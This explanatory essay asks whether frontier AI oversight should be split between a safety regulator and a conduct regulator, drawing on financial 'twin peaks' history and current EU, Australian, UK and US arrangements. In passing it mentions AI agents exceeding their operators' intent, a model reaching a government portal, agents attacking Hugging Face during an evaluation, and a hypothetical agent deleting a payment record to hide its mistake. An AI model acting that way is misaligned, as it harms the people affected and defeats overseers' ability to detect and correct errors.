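# Should frontier AI oversight be split between a safety regulator and a conduct regulator?

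## What would it mean to split oversight between safety and conduct?

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments considering binding oversight of these companies are concerned about two kinds of harm. A safety regulator is a public body that works to prevent large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, thieves copying a model, or a developer losing control of one. A conduct regulator is a public body that works to ensure companies treat users, customers and the public lawfully and fairly. It deals with harm to individual customers from misleading advertisements, careless handling of private conversations, or products that are bad for children. A government can set up one of each or give both jobs to a single integrated regulator.

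Most of the vocabulary for this choice comes from financial supervision, where governments have tried both single and split regulators for some thirty years. Besides writing rules and punishing those who break them, supervisors have continuing access to a firm's information and discretion to demand changes. Michael Taylor, a British writer on regulation, distinguishes their two traditional jobs in *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. Prudential regulation concerns whether a financial firm is sound, and conduct regulation concerns how it markets and sells its products. A structure with one regulator for each job is called "twin peaks".

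### Four ways to supervise one bank

A bank that accepts deposits, owns a life insurer and sells investment funds could run out of money, or its staff could talk a retired customer into buying a fund she does not understand. *Central banks and financial oversight* (Restoy, 2018) classifies countries' oversight arrangements by which authority handles each problem.

In a sectoral system, each industry has its own supervisor. The banking supervisor monitors banks' capital and their treatment of depositors, the insurance supervisor does both jobs for life insurers, and the securities supervisor does both for funds. A customer complains to the insurance supervisor if she bought a policy and to the securities supervisor if she bought a fund, even if the two are nearly the same investment.

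Hong Kong regulates finance by sector, but since 2002 the authority for a firm's main business has also supervised its sidelines, using the other authorities' rulebooks. When the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, some 43,700 local investors who had bought Lehman-linked products through 16 banks faced losses of about HK$20 billion. A legislative subcommittee concluded in 2012 that this supervisory arrangement was "largely ineffective" for banks' securities business, according to a research note by the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2023). By then, eligible investors could recover most of their money from the banks.

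An integrated regulator is a single authority that checks both a banking group's capital and what its branches tell customers when selling to them. Singapore has worked this way since 1984 and Germany since the early 2000s. If the regulator finds that a bank mis-sold funds on such a scale that full compensation would ruin it, the regulator weighs the customers' claims against the bank's solvency internally, and its chief answers for the result.

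Under twin peaks, each authority covers all the sectors. A prudential authority checks whether the bank and its insurer are sound, and a conduct authority checks how staff sell accounts, policies and funds, so the bank answers to both. In the compensation case, the tension between protecting customers and protecting solvency becomes a disagreement between two public authorities, which somebody has to settle.

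France and Italy also have two authorities, but they divide oversight by sector rather than following the twin peaks model. One body does both the prudential and the conduct work for banks and insurers, and the other oversees securities business and markets.

### Where twin peaks came from

In *The Genealogy and Topography of Twin Peaks*, Godwin and Schmulow trace the twin peaks model to Taylor's 1995 report for the Centre for the Study of Financial Innovation. Taylor argued that regulation had not kept up with changes in financial firms. Banks were forming ties with insurers and buying securities houses, and new products fitted none of the old legal categories. Barings, a merchant bank, collapsed that year because of trouble in its securities arm. In *Redrawing the regulatory map*, Taylor (1997) called for two government commissions, one for financial stability and one for consumer protection.

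An Australian inquiry under Stan Wallis, which began work in June 1996 and reported in March 1997, reached broadly similar conclusions. The inquiry complained in its chapter on *Conduct and Disclosure* that similar investments, such as unit trusts and investment-linked life policies, had very different disclosure requirements because different agencies regulated them. It wanted one conduct regulator and one prudential regulator for the whole financial system. Banking Day's *Recap* counts a third peak in the Wallis design, an institution for systemic stability and payments, and that role stayed with the Reserve Bank of Australia. On staffing, the inquiry recommended in *Coordination and Accountability* that the two new commissions set their own pay structures and put their headquarters in the main financial capitals instead of Canberra.

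Australia divided financial oversight between two regulators that opened on 1 July 1998. Costello (1998), then Australia's Treasurer, described the division in *Address on the Launch of the New Corporate and Financial Regulatory Framework*. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) would supervise the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, while the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) would handle conduct, disclosure and disputes across the financial system.

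Britain, where the idea began, rejected it. On 20 May 1997 the new Labour Chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced a single regulator, which became the Financial Services Authority (FSA). It replaced nine bodies and combined prudential and conduct work for banking, securities and insurance. Taylor, in *Financial Services and Markets Act*, gives several reasons for the choice, some of which have little to do with any theory of supervision. The government had just given the Bank of England freedom to set interest rates, and it thought poorly of the Bank as a supervisor of banks. The bill on the Bank's independence was a convenient way to move that job elsewhere. Labour also wanted to end what it saw as self-regulation in the City of London after a scandal over personal pension sales, and regulators had long asked for stronger powers against insider dealing.

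The FSA received its full legal powers at midnight on 30 November 2001. It lost its standing in the banking crisis of 2007–09, and the coalition government that took office in 2010 decided to break it up. The new Act received royal assent on 19 December 2012 (UK government, *Financial services bill receives royal assent*, 2012). On 1 April 2013, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, became responsible for the soundness of financial firms, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) became responsible for their conduct (BBC, *UK financial regulation overhauled*). A Financial Policy Committee at the Bank monitors the whole financial system and can give instructions to both.

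Britain splits oversight only for larger financial firms, a feature relevant to AI. According to the Hong Kong note, the PRA and the FCA both oversee about 1,500 of these firms, mainly banks and insurers. The FCA does both jobs for some 48,000 smaller firms, because their failure would hardly affect the wider system.

The Netherlands, Belgium, New Zealand and South Africa also adopted twin peaks, but Godwin and Schmulow found that only Australia kept the prudential regulator wholly outside the central bank. Taylor (2009), in *The Road From "Twin Peaks"*, thought some variant of twin peaks would work better in the United States than a single regulator, but Congress never created one. Jamaica announced a move to twin peaks in 2023. The Jamaica Observer's *Twin peaks regulation* (2023) explains the plan as a response to fraud at a securities dealer, Stocks and Securities Limited, and to lapses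 by its regulator. The missing money included around $13 million from the sprinter Usain Bolt's accounts, according to Margulies, in *Financial regulators*.

### How many countries split

*Financial supervisory architecture* (2018), a survey by Calvo and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute, provides the available count of reforms after the financial crisis. It shows fewer reforms, at least to whole supervisory structures, than the international wave of institutional reform described by Chitimira and Mavhuru (2024) in *A Comparative Analysis of the Design and Implementation of the Twin Peaks*. The survey covered 82 jurisdictions, three of which the researchers could not classify.

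| Model | Jurisdictions (of 79) |
|---|---|
| Sectoral | 38 |
| Integrated | 23 |
| Twin peaks | 9 |
| Other, chiefly two agencies divided by sector | 9 |

The nine jurisdictions with twin peaks, up from five a decade earlier, include South Africa, which was still putting its system in place. Between 2007 and 2018, only 11 jurisdictions changed their model, or 13 counting South Africa and China, and most of them moved away from the sectoral model. Restoy infers that governments cared less about keeping conflicting objectives apart than about the benefits of combining related work. The figures are old, and they measure only popularity. A country may keep its sectoral system because nobody has had a reason to make the political effort to replace it.

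Many institutions also don't fit these labels neatly. According to the researchers' VoxEU summary of the survey, countries with an integrated supervisor often have a separate consumer protection agency too. Countries that separate prudential and conduct work often leave the prudential oversight of investment firms or asset managers with the conduct authority, as Britain does for its smaller firms.

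### The original case for one regulator and for two

The blurring of the lines between banking, insurance and securities was an argument against supervising each sector separately, but it did not favour one replacement regulator over two. Taylor used it to argue for two, and Brown used it to argue for one. The two camps disagree about whether the same regulator should do both prudential and conduct work.

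*Revisiting the Rationale for a Single National Financial Services Regulator* (Briault, 2002) makes the case for combining them. Briault was a director of the FSA, which had held its full powers for about two months. He argued that a single regulator enjoys economies of scale and can send scarce specialists to wherever the risk is greatest. It can also treat similar firms consistently and resolve trade-offs between its objectives internally, and when something goes wrong, it is clear who is accountable. In a draft law that Briault quotes, the German government relied on the fact that banks, insurers and securities firms were selling similar products to the same customers. Taylor, in a set of slides from after the crisis, recalls a further point from an earlier Briault paper, that both kinds of supervisor examine much the same things in a firm: its management, systems and internal controls.

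Taylor argues in those slides that an agency with one objective can concentrate on it, and that the two jobs call for different skills. According to Godwin and Schmulow, conduct regulators tend to hire lawyers, who act after a breach, while prudential regulators tend to hire economists, who try to steer firms away from trouble beforehand. A merged body has to accommodate both approaches, and one may crowd out the other.

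Advocates of the split have not agreed on which job a merged regulator would neglect. The Wallis Inquiry thought consumer protection could become secondary if a prudential regulator were in charge of it. Taylor, looking back on the crisis, expected politicians to favour consumer protection, so that prudential work would suffer. Each prediction is a reason to separate the jobs, but together they suggest that a government cannot use the argument from focus to predict which one would be neglected.

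Accountability is also an argument for both designs. Briault argues that a single regulator is accountable because there is nobody else to blame. Under twin peaks, each regulator is accountable because it has only one job and cannot excuse failing at it by pointing to success at another. Both arguments seem sound, but they describe different benefits. A legislature should prefer the merger if it wants to know whom to question, and lean towards the split if it wants to know whether a particular job got done.

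Taylor makes only modest claims for his model. He observes that countries suffered in the financial crisis whatever their regulatory structure, and that a regulator's mandate, powers, resources and independence arguably matter more. He also thinks the structure of regulation should mirror that of the industry, so sectoral supervision may still suit a country with few financial conglomerates.

### The several businesses of one AI developer

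If Taylor is right about mirroring the industry, a government should begin with what a frontier developer does. It has at least five roles:

- It trains models. Training produces the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and whoever copies the weights has the model. Danger can arise at this stage, before there are any customers.
- It uses its own models inside the company, for example to write code or run experiments, sometimes before anyone outside has access to them. This is internal deployment.
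- It sells products to the public, such as chatbots and agents that act on a user's behalf.
- It supplies models to other businesses, which build them into their own products. The person who suffers from a fault may never have dealt with the developer.
- It works for governments, so that the state is its customer as well as its overseer.

A sectoral approach would divide AI oversight by use, with the medicines regulator covering medical advice, for example, and the banking supervisor covering credit decisions. Taylor's objection to sectoral supervision is stronger for AI than it was for finance in the 1990s, because a bank had to buy or build an insurance business to cross a regulatory boundary, while a general-purpose model crosses one whenever the user changes the subject. Sector regulators would also have no obvious basis for overseeing training or internal deployment, which belong to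 no sector.

Dividing oversight by objective fits better, though not perfectly. Training and internal deployment would fall mainly to a safety regulator, and selling to the public mainly to a conduct regulator. Supplying other businesses raises both safety and conduct concerns. Government work is awkward for either regulator, because procurement rules and secrecy may keep an ordinary regulator out. All five roles can also draw on the same model, so if the conduct regulator orders a developer to retrain a model to treat teenagers better, it may also behave differently in tests for dangerous abilities.

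A workable test for a safety duty is whether neglecting it could lead to severe harm that spreads beyond the developer's customers and that compensation could not undo. A conduct duty protects people in their dealings with the company. The size of the harm is not enough to tell the two apart. Between 1988 and 1995, British firms sold about eight million personal pensions, many to people who would have done better to stay in their employers' schemes. Taylor reports an early official estimate of up to 1.5 million unsuitable sales and £4 billion in compensation. Despite its enormous scale, this was a failure of conduct, because it consisted of many separate wrongs to customers whom firms could later compensate. Under this test, nine duties sort roughly as follows.

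| Duty | Safety regulator's interest | Conduct regulator's interest | Falls under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for biological misuse | Whether the model gives real help towards a weapon | Little | Safety |
| Protecting model weights | Whether thieves or hostile states could copy the model | Little | Safety |
| Controlling internal deployment | Whether staff can monitor and stop the model | Little, since no customer is involved | Safety |
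| Treatment of minors | Little | Age checks, suitable content, no exploitation | Conduct |
| Advertising claims | Only claims about safety | Whether any claim misleads buyers | Conduct, mostly |
| Incident reporting | Signs of misuse or loss of control | Losses to users and their redress | Both |
| Data protection | Records that allow staff to trace misuse | Lawful collection, limited storage, deletion | Both |
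| Cutting off suspicious users | Speed | Reasons and a fair appeal | Both |
| Information for business customers | Known dangers and limits on safe use | Honest description of what they are buying | Both |

Duties that fall under both regulators, such as incident reporting, do so for different reasons. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's money to the wrong supplier and then deletes the record of the payment. A conduct regulator would be concerned with the customer's loss, and a safety regulator mainly with the deletion, since a model that hides its mistakes is harder to control. If the developer files the case only as a customer complaint, the safety regulator may never hear of it.

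Safety and conduct goals conflict over data protection and the blocking of users. To find someone who assembles a dangerous recipe over many innocent-looking conversations, a developer has to keep and search those conversations, but users have an interest in the company keeping as little as possible. Closing a suspicious account quickly may stop a threat, but the faster a developer blocks accounts, the more often it will block harmless users, such as a virology student writing a thesis.

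What a developer tells business customers starts as a conduct matter but can become a safety one. A developer that overstates its model's reliability to a single hospital has misled a buyer. If it misleads hundreds of hospitals and power companies, they all depend on a model with the same flaw, and the model could fail at all of them at once. Finance has a precedent in American subprime mortgage lending, which Godwin and Schmulow describe as consumer abuse on a vast scale that helped to set off a financial crisis.

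This sorting gives some support to each side of the old argument. Taylor's point about different skills applies well to AI, since it takes microbiologists to judge a test for biological misuse and consumer lawyers to judge a misleading subscription offer. Briault's point about common material also applies, because both regulators would want the same incident files, the same user records and often the same test results.

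A government that chose the split would also have to decide who the conduct regulator is. Many countries already have consumer and data protection authorities that cover AI companies along with other businesses. In the 1990s, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission enforced consumer law across Australia's whole economy. The Wallis Inquiry recommended that a specialist conduct regulator take the lead in finance, because having two enforcers of the same rules would add cost and uncertainty. It would have left the commission's legal jurisdiction in place, with an operating agreement between the two regulators, so that no gap could open between finance and other industries.

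## Who oversees frontier AI developers now?

Frontier developers already answer to conduct regulators in most of the countries where they sell. In March 2023, more than a year before the European Union adopted its AI Act, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there for about a month. The authority used its existing powers, and consumer regulators can do the same. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can fine any company, including an AI developer, up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading customers.

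Powers to prevent large-scale harm are newer, and in some countries nobody holds them. A government that wants them is therefore usually deciding who should hold them, which could be an existing authority, a ministry, the institute that already tests models or a new body. It is seldom choosing between one new regulator and two. One way to judge how far each government has got is to ask who tests the models, who writes the rules, who receives incident reports and who can impose penalties.

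### The European Union's AI Office

Under the AI Act, in force since August 2024, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. National authorities oversee particular uses of AI, especially "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. Only the AI Office may supervise general-purpose models, according to *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026), a policy brief from the Berlin research institute interface.

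The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce any large-scale risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make the AI Office the closest to a working safety regulator in any jurisdiction discussed here, though it is a unit of the Commission's digital policy department and is not independent. The office also has some conduct work, because the same part of the act requires developers to respect copyright and to give technical information to businesses that build on their models.

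Supervising models and their uses separately is difficult when two companies are involved. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring tool that a software firm has built on OpenAI's model. The national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. If the tool wrongly rejects applicants because of a flaw in the model, the authority that receives the complaint has no power over the company that can fix the flaw. The act requires the two authorities to cooperate, but interface found no clear guidance on how they would run a joint investigation or handle requests for information.

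The AI Act already lets the AI Office supervise a product when the same company makes both the product and its underlying model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would give the office sole charge of most such products under the act. It would also postpone the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover. *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026) reports that by mid-March 2026 the European Parliament's committees had endorsed a version and the member states had agreed their negotiating position. The proposal would bring more of a frontier developer's business under one office, while other authorities would remain responsible for privacy and consumer law.

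### Poland's single commission and Ireland's thirteen authorities

Each member state decides how to organise its share of the work. By early 2026, 19 of the 27 had named or proposed their market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products on sale, and 17 of those had divided the job among existing regulators. Germany and Hungary chose two each, Sweden 11 and France 14. Only Lithuania and Poland picked a single body. Lithuania chose its communications regulator, while Poland set out to create a new body, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI).

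The Polish government gave two reasons, both based on the scarcity of AI specialists: it would be wasteful for every regulator to build its own team, and the agencies would bid against one another for the same few people. Briault made much the same case for Britain's single financial regulator.

A single commission is unlikely to know enough about medicine, lending, schools and policing. Poland's answer is to include representatives of the competition authority, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecoms regulator among the commission's members, so bodies that do conduct work would take part in its decisions. Companies would also have one place, the commission, to ask for a binding opinion on how the act applies to a particular product.

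Poland's plan for an AI commission shrank as it went through government. In September 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs wanted an independent agency with 100 staff by 2027 and a ten-year budget of 448 million zloty, about €105 million. The Ministry of Finance objected that the AI Act did not require a new agency, and at one point suggested housing the commission inside the telecoms regulator. The draft of February 2026 cut the cost to about 278 million zloty (€65 million) by having the digital ministry's own staff serve the commission. The draft still promises that the commission will act independently, but a late change left the ministry's director general in control of those staff, with only a duty to "cooperate" with the commission's chair. Parliament had not received the bill at that stage and could still change it.

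Ireland, by contrast, named 13 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities in September 2025 and announced a National AI Office that was due to open by August 2026. The office coordinates the 13 authorities, lends them technical experts, deals with the EU, and runs a scheme in which companies can test products under supervision. It has no market surveillance powers.

The scarcity of experts, which Poland cites, is a good reason to put them in one place, but Ireland's design suggests that they can advise several regulators from there. A government could likewise have a safety regulator and a conduct regulator share a technical staff. Success probably depends on whether the shared office can hire well and whether busy authorities consult it, and neither country has an enforcement record yet. The Polish and Irish authorities mostly deal with companies that use AI, so the AI Office would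 still supervise the underlying models.

### Australia's planned safety regulator

Australia, which opened the first pair of twin peaks regulators in 1998, now plans a separate regulator for AI safety. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the plan on 10 November 2026, two months after news broke that an OpenAI model had gained access to a government Medicare portal. The plan places six duties on frontier developers, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes most of them. Companies would have to assess risks, let independent evaluators examine their models, publish their safety frameworks and notify the regulator promptly of incidents. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that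 they would also have to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment, so the regulator's work would begin before a model had any customers.

The duties would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Since the leading developers train their models elsewhere, the government's main leverage is its control over their access to Australian customers. The government defines frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, but the legislation will need a more exact definition before companies can tell whether it covers them.

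Australia would keep testing and enforcement in separate bodies. Its AI safety institute, a government body that tests models and researches their risks, has begun testing frontier systems. The new regulator would work with the institute, check compliance and impose penalties that Albanese called "significant".

AI developers may also face criminal liability in Australia. A review of the Medicare incident recommended that the government be able to prosecute "egregious regulatory non-compliance". It also proposed an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model they built from doing harm, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026). Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but this may not commit him to criminal penalties, because Xinhua reports that the review asked the government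 only to consider them. When he spoke, the government was still drafting the legislation and had set no date for introducing it.

Several ministers are working separately on conduct. In the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, the communications minister leads on a "digital duty of care" that would require AI companies to address potential harms in advance. The attorney-general is consulting on privacy law. An assistant minister is examining whether consumer law is adequate for shops that set prices by monitoring their customers and for AI agents that buy things on a user's behalf. An Office of AI, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page dates to 15 July 2026, does some of the coordination. It is also preparing a national AI standard that includes copyright protection and energy and water rules for data centres.

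If all this becomes law, Australia will have something close to a split by objective, with one safety regulator and several conduct regulators. Their work could still overlap. For example, a developer whose chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers might have to show under the duty of care that it had foreseen the problem, and the safety regulator would already hold a risk assessment for the same model. The government calls both kinds of work "safety", so the term doesn't distinguish the two mandates.

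### Britain's tester without powers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since 2023, but only with the developers' consent. No British law deals specifically with frontier AI safety. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee explained that a developer may therefore decline to show AISI a new model before release, decline to disclose an incident, or release a model that AISI thinks is too dangerous.

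The committee lists ten gaps. The state has no legal power to obtain models or stop a release, and nobody independently checks developers' safety claims. Developers have no general duty to report incidents or to produce safety evidence before a release. Controls on training and internal deployment are too weak, and so are the safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. Britain has not defined which risks are acceptable. Whistleblowers are poorly protected, and people who suffer harm have inadequate means of redress.

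Redress is the only item on that list that is mainly a conduct matter, but the committee's wider programme covers both mandates. The committee proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and a framework of digital rights with remedies for the public. It also asks the government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would work together.

Ministers have moved towards regulation but have not committed to a regulator. In September 2026 Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about incidents that summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had each reported some of these, so if AISI became the safety regulator, another body would need to investigate accidents in AISI's own laboratory. Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee that the government was keeping "the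 full range of potential interventions under consideration".

On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, offered MPs four non-binding principles, including rapid incident reporting and checks by independent experts, who might work inside the laboratories. He presented them as the start of an international conversation ahead of Britain's G20 presidency. In the same session, the MP Liam Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Independent checks are less useful if the company being checked decides how much of the findings the public can read.

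The UK government's first binding powers over frontier AI developers may come through a cybersecurity law. On 19 October it tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with the details left to secondary legislation after consultation. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes a much larger power, with broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. Smith criticises the clause and wants more scrutiny of it, but the two accounts are compatible because a power can be wider than the purpose ministers give for it.

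In Smith's reading, the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company or a data centre uses its model. This approach is unusual because it depends on the developer's customers, and a powerful model that the developer used only internally might not be covered. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as going through Parliament. The MPs' committee had said in October, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), that it would judge the bill's protections against the evidence it was hearing from developers and their former employees.

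Smith also warns that regulation reduces Britain's access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The figures give any government with a small market good reason for caution, but they are weak evidence against a safety regulator in particular, because Britain had none at the time.

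Many regulators oversee conduct in Britain, but there are gaps between their remits. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many bodies deal with some AI harms but none coordinates their work, so some people who are harmed cannot get redress.

More than a quarter of British consumers trust chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for financial advice, according to Sheldon Mills of the Financial Conduct Authority (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*). Someone who gets bad advice from a regulated adviser has recourse, but the FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots. Mills wants a review of whether it should. He also worries that financial firms depend on so few technology suppliers that one failure could spread through the financial system, which is closer to a safety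 regulator's concern than a conduct regulator's.

### Export controls and state laws in the United States

The United States has no federal regulator dedicated to frontier AI, but its government has forced a developer to withdraw its models, which neither Britain nor Australia yet has clear legal power to do. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models came back on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's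 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

The Commerce Department also contains the government's main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers, so one department has both the testers and a legal means of stopping a model. But it lacks a statute that sets out which risks are unacceptable, what evidence would satisfy the government and how developers can contest a decision. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was declining in early November to release details of the framework. Without them, outsiders can hardly judge whether officials treat rival companies alike.

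The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal conduct regulator and enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The FTC can investigate any developer that deceives its customers, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban without a more specific rule or an earlier order against that company.

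Congress has not passed safety statutes for frontier AI, but some states have. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in internal deployment, which few other laws cover.

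Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The emergency office can collect reports and pass on warnings, but it has no mandate to approve models and lacks the continuing access and discretion of a financial supervisor.

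General law enforcers can act on safety failures. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents attacked during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

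General law matters partly because SB 53 is limited. The act counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurts nobody would have to qualify some other way, for instance because the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. General law has no such threshold, but a lawsuit comes after the event, and a judge who rules on one company's past behaviour is poorly placed to monitor what it trains next. California's attorney general enforces both SB 53 and consumer law, so one office can seek penalties for both safety and conduct failures, even though incident reports go to another.

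New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, sets up an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises both the soundness and the conduct of banks and insurers under state law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing amendments with the legislature that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. DFS has set financial firms the same deadline for reporting cyberattacks since 2017, so it has experience of receiving urgent reports. Unlike California's emergency office, the new office can make rules. As in California, fines are a matter for the attorney general and the courts. They can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

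Because the office is inside DFS, New York does not have to build a regulator from scratch. The department knows how to examine reluctant companies, but it will have to hire people who can judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Both state laws also face federal pressure. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

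### The division of work in December 2026

The jurisdictions in the table differ most in how they connect testing to enforcement. The EU's AI Office can test a model and begin the process that leads to a fine. Australia plans to keep its testers outside the regulator, which will depend on their findings. In Britain, nobody has to act on the testers' findings. The table covers only safety oversight, but consumer and privacy law also applies in every jurisdiction listed.

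| Jurisdiction | Who tests models | Who makes binding rules | Who receives incident reports | Who can punish | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers; the AI Office can run its own evaluations | EU lawmakers | AI Office | European Commission | In force; fines for model developers possible since August 2026 |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute; independent evaluators under the plan | Parliament | The planned regulator | The planned regulator | Announced November 2026; no date for legislation |
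| United Kingdom | AISI, with developers' consent | Nobody for frontier safety as a whole | Nobody, under any general duty | Existing regulators, under their own laws | AI powers in a cyber bill before Parliament |
| United States, federal | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, by agreement | No frontier safety statute | Nobody, under any general duty | Commerce Department, through export controls | Voluntary framework; details unpublished |
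| California | Developers | State legislature | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general, through the courts | In force since January 2026; state suing OpenAI |
| New York | Developers | State legislature and DFS | DFS | Attorney general, through the courts | Takes effect January 2027 |

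## Have split or merged financial supervisors done better?

Researchers have compared financial supervisors across as many as 140 countries without finding a reliable advantage for either merged or split ones. They have some evidence that banks hold fewer bad loans where the supervisor is independent of both the government and the central bank. That evidence also has problems, but it is somewhat stronger than the evidence for any effect of the number of supervisors.

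"Supervisory structure" can mean how many bodies supervise finance, whether the central bank is one of them, or how independent and well resourced they are. Studies often mix these up, and reforms often change more than one of them together. Britain's creation of the FSA changed all three, so the later record of British banks is not enough on its own to tell which change was responsible.

Four studies supply most of the figures, and each measures success differently. *A Cross-Country Analysis of the Bank Supervisory Framework and Bank Performance* (Barth, Nolle and colleagues, 2002) uses bank profits. *Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?* (Čihák and Podpiera, 2006) uses official grades for the supervisors themselves. *Who Should Supervise?* (Eichengreen and Dincer, 2011) mainly uses bad loans, meaning loans that borrowers are failing to repay. *The Economic Crisis* (Quintyn, Vega Pansini and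 Masciandaro, 2011) compares how well economies held up in the global financial crisis.

| Study | Countries | Period | What the researchers compared | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barth and colleagues | 55 | Mostly 1999 | One bank supervisor or several; central bank's role; range of firms covered; independence | Bank profits |
| Čihák and Podpiera | 65 for banking; 36 for banking, insurance and securities together | Mostly 2000–02 | One prudential supervisor for all three sectors, or any other arrangement | Compliance with international standards; staff numbers |
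| Eichengreen and Dincer | Up to 140 | 1998–2010 | Independent agency, dependent agency or central bank | Bad loans, bank capital, deposit rates, banking crises |
| Quintyn and colleagues | 90 | 2008–09 | Degree of unification; central bank's role; independence and accountability | Economic growth |

### One supervisor or several

Barth and colleagues studied about 2,370 banks. In their first set of regressions, banks in countries with a single bank supervisor had annual pre-tax profits that were higher by about 0.8% of assets than those of banks in countries with several. This is a large difference, since the average bank in the sample earned only about 2%. The regressions controlled for each bank's finances and for national conditions such as income, growth and deposit insurance.

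The result disappeared when Barth and colleagues used a different handbook to classify countries as having one bank supervisor or several. The handbook classified nine countries, including France, Japan and Canada, differently from the original source. The result also disappeared when they treated deposit insurers as supervisors, which moved 37 countries from the "single" group to the "multiple" group. They concluded that structure has at most a weak influence on profits. Profit is an odd test of supervision, since a lax supervisor can raise profits for years by letting banks take more risk.

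Čihák and Podpiera used a more direct measure. Assessors, mostly from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, had graded countries against the Basel Core Principles, the international standard for bank supervision. They added up 30 of these grades for each country, each from 1 to 4, for a maximum score of 120. The 12 countries with merged supervisors scored about 14 points more than the rest, equivalent to one grade higher on 14 of the 30 items.

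However, the countries with merged supervisors were also richer. Adjusting for the general quality of regulation in each country reduced the gap to 8 points. Adjusting for income instead reduced it to about 5 points, which could easily be chance. The study's margin of error ranges from a 5-point disadvantage for merged supervisors to a 14-point advantage, so it does not show that merging makes no difference.

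In insurance and securities, merged supervisors still scored roughly a third to two-fifths of a grade higher on four of eight components after the adjustment for income. Only one of those four results is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and it is weak evidence because the researchers made twelve such comparisons, counting banking.

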